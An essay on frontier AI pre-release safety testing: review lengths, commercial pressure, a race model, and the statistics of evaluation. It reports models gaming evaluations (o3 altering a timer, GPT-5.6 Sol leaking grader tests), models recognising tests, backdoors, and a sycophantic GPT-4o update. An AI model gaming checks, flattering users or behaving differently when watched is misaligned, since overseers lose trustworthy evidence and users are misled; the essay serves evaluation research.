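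In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its o3 model. People involved said that tests were less thorough, resources were too few, and the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who thought the company should be more cautious with newer models, not less. METR had more time, but wrote that it still considered the three weeks it spent evaluating o3 and the smaller o4-mini short.

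OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the change, because rerunning existing tests on a new model is much faster than designing them. But some tests can't be fully automated because they need new data, further training of the model or outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models.

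For 2026 there are more dates, but they measure different things:

| Model | Reported time | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 6 months | Tests and further training | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Unnamed employees and an unnamed company representative |
| o3, 2025 | Days for some testers, 3 weeks for METR | Tests by staff and outsiders | Unnamed testers; METR |
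| Mythos-class models, 2026 | About 4 months | Restricted use while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards | Amodei |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | 13 days | Limited preview and further government tests | OpenAI's release dates |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | About 30 days at most | Voluntary government review | Inferred from the dates of the framework and the release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 10 business days | METR's evaluation | METR |

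The 2026 figures show that companies and the government have spent weeks or months on models with unusually dangerous cyber abilities. An outside evaluator of an ordinary flagship model may still get two weeks. None of the figures gives the full length of a developer's own review, so they can't show whether reviews in general are still getting shorter.

### What a few weeks are worth

The research institute Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Suppose a company has finished a model that, if released immediately, would lead for seven weeks before a competitor releases a better one. If the company spends the first four of those weeks on a review, its model will lead for only three.

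Prices also fall while review delays a model's release. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. If the rate of decline was steady, the price fell about 15% a month.

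The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which means Anthropic has to replace its main products about twice a year. The figure doesn't mean that a six-month pause in releases would cut revenue by 80%, because many customers move from an older Claude model to a newer one, and some would have kept paying for the older one.

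Customers can also leave quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage rather than regular subscriptions, according to *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers have no long-term contract. A software company with annual subscriptions can have the second-best product for a few months and lose little revenue, but Anthropic might lose sales within weeks.

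Anthropic's costs are less flexible. Muppidi and Hirsch count up to $807 billion in contracts for computing power and other infrastructure. Anthropic can cancel some of them, but it must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the computers. It signed these contracts expecting rapid growth, but growth has been uneven. The Irish Times reports that the analyst Henry Blodget calculated that monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Part of the decline may be a normal summer lull.

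On the other hand, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, so a few weeks' delay would not threaten its survival. Its managers are also well protected from impatient shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects as well as those of its investors. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board, and the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic could take longer over reviews if its leaders wanted to, but they have said the company must stay at the frontier to influence the rest of the industry, which gives them a non-financial reason to hurry.

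Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. It adds that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But because Claude now does much of the company's research, new models might also arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The filing lists safety incidents, government intervention and damage to the company's reputation as possible results, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

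Lawyers list anything that might go wrong, however unlikely, so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. These warnings therefore show that Anthropic takes the trade-off seriously enough to disclose it, but not how often revenue has changed a safety decision. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Commercial pressure can influence those calls even when everyone follows the rules.

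The researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later left. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

### What it cost to hold Mythos back

On 21 October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. One was to hold back its Mythos-class models from February to June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) includes his estimate of the loss: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

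Four months is a long time in this market because open models trail closed ones by only about that much on average, according to Epoch AI's estimate in TechCentral.ie. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at writing cyber exploits.

Yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing during the delay. It rose 145% from the first quarter to the second, when almost no customers could buy a Mythos-class model, and 45% in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Revenue might have grown even faster in the second quarter with Mythos on sale, so the delay may still have cost the company sales. But a company can do very well for a few months without selling its best model if its other models are good enough.

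Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, either. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued in April that a shortage of computing power had probably contributed. Anthropic had just stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent software, and its chat service had been up only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone, it gave up fewer sales by waiting. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't contradict Anthropic's safety concerns, but it makes Mythos a less certain example of a company giving up revenue for safety.

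Some safeguards kept costing money after the model went on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames part of the weak third quarter on the rule that lets Anthropic keep Fable customers' data. Anthropic introduced the rule partly to detect attacks. Mowshowitz also mentions unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and claims that usage drops in summer, so nobody can tell how many sales were lost because of the rule. Amodei says that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

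### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses game theory to show how competition can make careful teams take risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a team's score is

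score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the team's safety level, which ranges from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk of disaster).

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. When e is 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

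Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Each extra win is worth e × s, the difference between its own safe success and a rival's. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

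s = μ / (n × e)

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It is higher when capability varies a lot, because cutting safety then does less to change who wins.

For example, if two teams compete with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its position, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The more capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose they learn that Alpha's capability is 0.8 and Beta's is 0.5. If Alpha stays at a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. Beta can then cut its safety level to 0.1, score 0.4 and win. Beta would have only a 10% chance of succeeding safely, but it prefers that to losing. To stop Beta from winning, Alpha has to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which raises its score to just above 0.5. Beta could score only 0.5 even with no safety at all, which would guarantee a disaster. Alpha still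 wins, but the chance of disaster is now about 70%.

If Beta's capability had been 0.7, Alpha would have had to cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would have been 90%. A narrow lead is dangerous in this game because the leader can't take many precautions and stay ahead. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two informed teams and 50% with two ignorant ones. With five teams, it is 83% if they are informed and 80% if they are ignorant.

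Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when enmity is very low, an extra team can slightly reduce it. This is because the most capable of three teams is likely to be better than the best of two, and can be safer without losing its lead. Lowering enmity reduces the risk more reliably. If Alpha and Beta each thought a rival's safe success was half as good as their own, and neither knew its position, both would choose full safety.

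The finding about information concerns what the teams in the game learn about capability. Companies already learn about each other's capabilities from benchmarks and customers. The finding doesn't show that companies should hide their safety methods. A company that knew its rival was being careful might have less reason to rush.

The game also suggests why a common rule could help. Suppose both teams must keep a safety level of at least 0.5. Beta's best possible score is then 0, so Alpha can raise its safety level to almost 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from about 70% to about 20%. The rule makes Alpha safer than the minimum because Alpha no longer has to guard against a reckless Beta. This supports OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on shared thresholds.

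The game exaggerates the pressure of real competition. A company that comes second still has customers and can release another model two months later, so it loses much less than a team that comes second in the game. A real review may also improve the product, whereas safety in the game only slows a team down.

Enmity may be a more realistic part of the game. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that careful developers should be at the frontier because otherwise others would get there first. A company that distrusts its rivals' safety work has a sincere reason to want to beat them, and in the game, wanting to beat them makes it take more risk.

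### When a company stops testing

In the game, a disaster is equally bad for every team. Much of the harm from an AI product would instead fall on people who have no share in the company's profits. That gives a developer a reason to stop testing too soon even if it has no rivals.

Here is a made-up example. A company is deciding whether to test a model for one more week. There is a 2% chance that the extra week will reveal a fault and prevent $5 billion of harm. The expected value of the week is therefore

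0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

The week's delay would cost the company $50 million in profit. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would keep testing, because the week would save it $100 million. But if lawsuits, lost customers and repairs would cost it only a tenth of the harm, the week would save it only $10 million, and it would release the model.

| | Everyone's losses | The company's share |
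|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented by one more week | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the delay | At most $50 million, if customers lose little | $50 million |
| Better choice | Test for another week | Release now |

The total cost to society may be lower than $50 million because some of the lost profit goes to competitors. But it could be higher if customers badly need the model, for example to find flaws in their own software.

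A company with these costs keeps testing only while another week has at least a 10% chance of preventing the harm. If it counted everyone's losses, it would keep testing until the chance fell below 1%. Suppose the chance is 12% in the first week and halves every week after that, as testers find the easier faults first. The company stops after one week, but it should have tested for four. The three extra weeks would have cost $150 million and prevented an expected $525 million of harm.

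The $50 million is plausible for a large developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, Mowshowitz reports, or about $1.3 billion a week. A week's delay would cost the company $50 million if it cut profit by about 4% of that week's revenue. The other two figures are much harder to estimate. Nobody knows the chance that another week of tests will find a catastrophic fault, and a manager who wants to launch can easily persuade colleagues that it is close to zero. A company can limit the temptation to do this by fixing the length of the main tests before it sets a launch date.

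### Whether caution pays

Several things could make a company bear more of the harm or earn more from being careful.

Business customers have good reasons to pay for some kinds of safety, since they don't want an agent that deletes their files or uploads their data. A reputation for safety may help Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over a year. On Vercel, a platform that sends requests to many different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many buyers will pay extra for Claude, but they may be paying for ability rather than safety, and neither figure separates the two.

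Buyers also have little reason to pay for protections that mainly help strangers. A bank gains nothing directly from a filter that stops someone else from designing a pathogen, and it may be annoyed when the filter blocks its own harmless requests. For these risks, customers probably put less pressure on a developer than its competitors do.

Liability could fill part of that gap. In the example above, the company would be indifferent between testing and releasing if courts made it pay for half the harm, and would keep testing if they made it pay for more. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. Insurers may also lack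 the expertise to judge these risks, according to CBS News. If they developed it, they could charge less for well-tested models, and a longer review would then save a company money straight away.

A company might also test longer to avoid losses from a government order. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. He saw this as a chilling effect on research. The same fear could also lead a company to find and fix a weakness before officials hear about it, but only if the company can predict what would trigger an order. Linthicum expected the dispute to end within 48 hours of his remarks, but it lasted another two weeks.

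The delays of 2026 are the strongest evidence that companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed a large training run. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that any slowdown had to be industry-wide, yet a month later it also adopted a short waiting period on its own. But neither company stopped selling its existing models, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing new ones in the autumn. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The training run would have produced revenue only later, so postponing it was easier than holding back a finished product.

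Investors may even reward caution. When Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic was then worth about $380 billion, and in November its public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion. Most of that rise probably reflects revenue growth, but withholding the model evidently didn't deter investors.

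On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, WPXI reported. The rise may not mean that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares had been swinging widely since they started trading. They sold for $83 in the offering and had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. By the last close before the announcement, they had recovered to about $92.

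Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and 11% shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, and the rise reached 15.9% only at the close. That pattern fits buying by index funds at least as well as it fits enthusiasm for the essay.

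Investors had also known about the delay since the prospectus came out in October. The essay added a date and a longer explanation. At most, the price shows that they did not consider six weeks a serious loss for a company with so much cash. It is weak evidence of how they would react if a safety review kept Anthropic's next main product off the market for the same six weeks.

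## What testing can find in the time available

A company that has time for another six weeks of testing still has to judge what it would learn from them. Frequent faults usually show up within days. Rare ones may not show up even if the company runs as many tests as it can, and others stay hidden because nobody has thought of the right test.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. If testers pick n conversations at random, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

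(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For a product with 100 million conversations a day, the bound works out like this:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
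| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers a day, but not 30,000 answers that help people plan attacks.

Some published test sets are tiny. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 gave no unsafe answers about extremist propaganda, while o4-mini scored 93%. OpenAI noted that this category had only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini handled 28 correctly. A perfect score on 30 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%, so the result doesn't establish that o3 was safer.

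A person who needs one minute to read each answer would take about four working weeks to mark 10,000 answers and about eight years to mark a million. Companies therefore use other AI models as graders, but these models also make mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound that the test puts on the failure rate doubles.

A company that retrains the model to fix a failure also has to start counting again.

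### Why real use weakens the bound

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they are a random sample of what customers will do, but neither is usually true. A team might write 100 scenarios and have a program reword each of them 100 times. That makes 10,000 tests, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the team learns little more than it would from 100 tests. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

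An average can also hide failures in a small group. Suppose 1% of conversations are with people in a mental health crisis. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 of these, and even if testers found no failures among them, the group's failure rate could still be 3%. That could mean 30,000 failures a day among a million such people. Testers can reduce this problem by writing many more tests for the group, but only if they have identified it.

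Tests can also be harsher than real use. For one test of bias, OpenAI chose prompts that it considered about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, then divided the result by ten to estimate how biased the model would be in practice. This is reasonable when a company has plenty of ordinary conversations to compare with, but it has none for a product that nobody has used yet.

The bound means very little for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. They try one after another until something works, then share it. Testers have to guess what attackers will try, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software people use with it.

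### What extra weeks allow testers to do

More time lets testers do more work and different kinds of work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares short and long periods of access for outside evaluators.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompts, use known attacks and run public benchmarks. They often find only the obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of the model's abilities. They usually don't have time to design a new test or build a good scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. They may not have time to repeat a test that went wrong, so a crash in the test software can make a model look incapable.

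Evaluators with at least 20 business days can design tests for a particular model, fix them when they break, and run them often enough to get reliable statistics. The European Union's code of practice treats that as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and METR later had half the recommended time with Claude Opus 5.5.

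Charnock and colleagues based their comparison on earlier research, published evaluations and discussions with experts. They didn't count how many faults evaluators found each week. Their account of what people can do in a given time is convincing, but it can't show whether 20 days is enough.

One report about GPT-4 suggests that a review of 20 business days, or about four weeks, may be too short to find dangerous capabilities. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, an unnamed person told the Financial Times in 2025 that testers had discovered such capabilities in GPT-4 two months into its six-month review.

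The Financial Times (2023) had earlier reported one alarming result from the six months. A tester named White connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI was then able to prevent such answers before releasing the model more widely. It is unclear whether this was the discovery that took two months, but it shows why discoveries can come late, since White had to think of giving the model those tools before he could see how it would use them.

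The two-month figure comes from one person's memory of a single model, GPT-4. Its testers had few ready-made tests for dangerous abilities, and a team with today's tests might find the same things in days. The case is good evidence that testers can make serious discoveries late in a review, but it is a poor guide to how long the next review should last.

METR had three weeks to test o3. It used only simple scaffolds and expected that more effort would bring out higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

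METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time. Even a hurried team will probably see a fault that occurs in 1% of attempts, because it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts, but a fault that occurs once in a million attempts has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000.

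### How deeply testers can look

Evaluators can sometimes make up for a lack of time if the developer gives them deeper access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers. It may include versions of the model that don't refuse, and the model's chain of thought.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Evaluators may also be able to fine-tune the model on their own data.
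- **White-box access** lets them see and change the model's internal calculations.

Access to word probabilities can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose evaluators want to know how likely a model is to answer a request with a particular forbidden sentence. With black-box access, they might ask 10,000 times, never see the sentence, and conclude that its probability is probably below 0.03%. With grey-box access, they can calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence, even if the result is one in a million. This works only for a sentence they already have in mind, and the model could give the same dangerous help in different words.

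White-box access helps evaluators find faults that ordinary prompts almost never trigger. An extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. Evaluators could send millions of prompts without including the phrase. By examining or altering the model's internal calculations, they may find signs of the behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Researchers have shown the value of these methods mostly on open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed one.

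Deeper access also takes time to use, so a company can't offer it in place of a longer review. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already manage the security risks and offer grey-box access for at least 20 business days. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was broad by the standards of the time but would still count as black-box.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a failed review. It explains how a model update that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse got through the company's tests, even though some of its expert testers thought the update was "off".

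OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, engineers combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

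The update then went through the usual review. It generally did well on automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the review measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

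OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because users who tried it had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

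OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem came from impressions or indirect measurements. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review, planned an extra trial with volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

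### Whether more time would have helped

OpenAI's account doesn't include the length of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it was rushed. But more time on the same tests would probably have made the decision worse. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so testing with more users would have given OpenAI even stronger evidence for launching.

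Willison (2025) wrote that the "biggest miss" seemed to be that OpenAI had followed its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of the expert testers. OpenAI largely accepted this criticism in its new rules.

The choice of tests seems to me at least as important

A tester's vague feeling about a new model is hard to act on, because testers always notice small oddities and a company that cancelled a launch for each one would rarely release anything. With GPT-4o, a sycophancy test would have turned that feeling into a measurement. Testers could, for example, have shown the model the same bad business plan twice, once as an idea the user was proud of and once as a stranger's, and compared its advice. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had related research under way, but had not yet made that work part of its review.

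A delay would have helped if the testers had used it to find out what felt wrong. An unexplained warning from an experienced tester is a good reason to postpone a launch for a few days and design a test for it, even when it doesn't justify cancelling the launch.

### Tests on a version that nobody buys

A long review can still test a different version of a model from the one released. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, outside red teamers and the company's own tests for severe risks used a near-final checkpoint, while its other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI considered the earlier results applicable because the base model was the same and the later training had only improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats.

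That reasoning is stronger for some risks than for others. A little extra training probably won't teach a model much new biology. But a model that follows instructions better may complete long tasks it used to abandon, which matters for cyberattacks. The GPT-4o update came from post-training, and it changed the model's behavior enough that OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI did better with a smaller model, o3-mini. It ran every evaluation on the launched version except red teaming and two tests of persuasion with human participants, according to the *o3-mini System Card*. The exceptions all needed people, so they take longer to arrange than automated tests. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then develops further. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could support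 that claim by repeating a sample of the human tests on the final version and publishing any differences.

A longer review can increase the mismatch between the copy evaluators are testing and the current model, because engineers have more time to make changes. The developer can avoid this by freezing the model during the main tests.

### Weak attempts and recognised tests

A model can score low because testers failed to draw out its full ability. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might be with better preparation. The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 had scored so badly on many of OpenAI's tests for severe risks that he didn't take them seriously as measures of its ability.

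More time helps with this problem only if testers use it to improve their methods. Running a poor scaffold 10,000 times instead of 100 gives a more precise measurement of the model's performance with that scaffold, but doesn't show what the model could do with a better one.

Repetition helps even less when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 1,000 then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% rather than 0.03%. If it recognises every test, clean results provide no such evidence, however many there are. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, so the effect is hard to correct for.

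Claude Fable 5.2 apparently changed its behaviour in this way in peralice's small experiment, and METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. More realistic tests would help. So would access to the model's reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### How to count cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. According to Transformer, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimated the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs.

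GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, for example, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
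|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. There is a reasonable argument for each rule. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, so the score may understate its ability. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

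The estimate of 270 hours is also far outside the range of the tests, since the longest task takes a person about a day. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

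Another few weeks might have improved the measurement. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold affect how often a model cheats, so it could have rewritten the tasks, closed the loopholes and tried again. But someone would have to check the results, which is slow. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how evaluators looked for cheating by o3. On one set of tasks, they first inspected only suspiciously high scores. When they read every run of the affected tasks, they found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. On another set, they used an AI model to flag suspicious runs. Both the model and the check for high scores raised many false alarms.

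METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that training had reduced the misbehaviour or that the tests no longer detected it. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which, so an ordinary test before release isn't enough.

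### Whether other methods can replace time

Automation, OpenAI's main answer to complaints about short reviews, gives a company time to use larger samples and repeat all the tests on the final checkpoint. But the automated tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it, and METR's experience with models cheating on tests shows that people still have to read many of the results.

Testing during training gives evaluators more time without delaying the release. In its summary of METR's findings on o3, OpenAI wrote that capability tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development may be important. Designing tests and fixing the software that runs them is the slow part of the work, and evaluators can do it with early checkpoints. They can then run the finished tests on the release version in a few days. For GPT-5,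 OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints. Starting with early checkpoints seems the best way to fit a serious review into a short schedule, as long as the company leaves enough time at the end to repeat the tests and act on the results.

Monitoring after release finds rare faults much faster than any test. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 100 times a day in a product with 100 million conversations a day. Monitoring also covers real use, which tests may not resemble, and this is one reason to open access in stages. But someone still has to look for the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test involved real users, and the fault was missed because they liked the model.

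OpenAI says that it tests extensively before launch for the severe dangers it knows about, and that real use helps it notice subtler problems such as changes in tone. This distinction is sensible because a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot after four days, but it can't recall instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them. Monitoring can't replace testing before release for dangers of that kind.

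### How to measure the value of another week

Nobody appears to have published a count of the serious faults found in each extra week of testing. Without one, neither a manager who claims that another week would be useless nor a tester who claims that it is essential can prove it.

A study could give several teams the same frozen checkpoint and randomly assign each team a review of one, two, four or eight weeks. The teams would need to know their deadline from the start, because a team with one week plans differently from a team with eight. Some would get black-box access and others grey-box access. Each team would record when it found each fault and how many hours of work that took. Experts who didn't know which team had found a fault would judge how serious it was.

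The researchers would also need to estimate how many faults everyone missed. If two teams work independently, the researchers can use the overlap between their findings to make this estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy faults and overlook the same difficult ones.

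As a second check, researchers could train copies of a model to flatter users in certain situations, or to misbehave after a particular phrase, without telling the testers. Because the researchers would know how many faults they had planted in each copy, they could measure what share the testers found each week. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also check whether the faults that customers discover in the original model after release were already present in the frozen checkpoint.

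Serious faults are rare and only a few frontier models appear each year, so the study would need to cover several models from more than one company for its averages to be informative. Developers could start sooner by using their own records. For example, if OpenAI kept dated notes from GPT-4's six months of testing, it could publish when testers found each dangerous ability and how many weeks passed without a new one.
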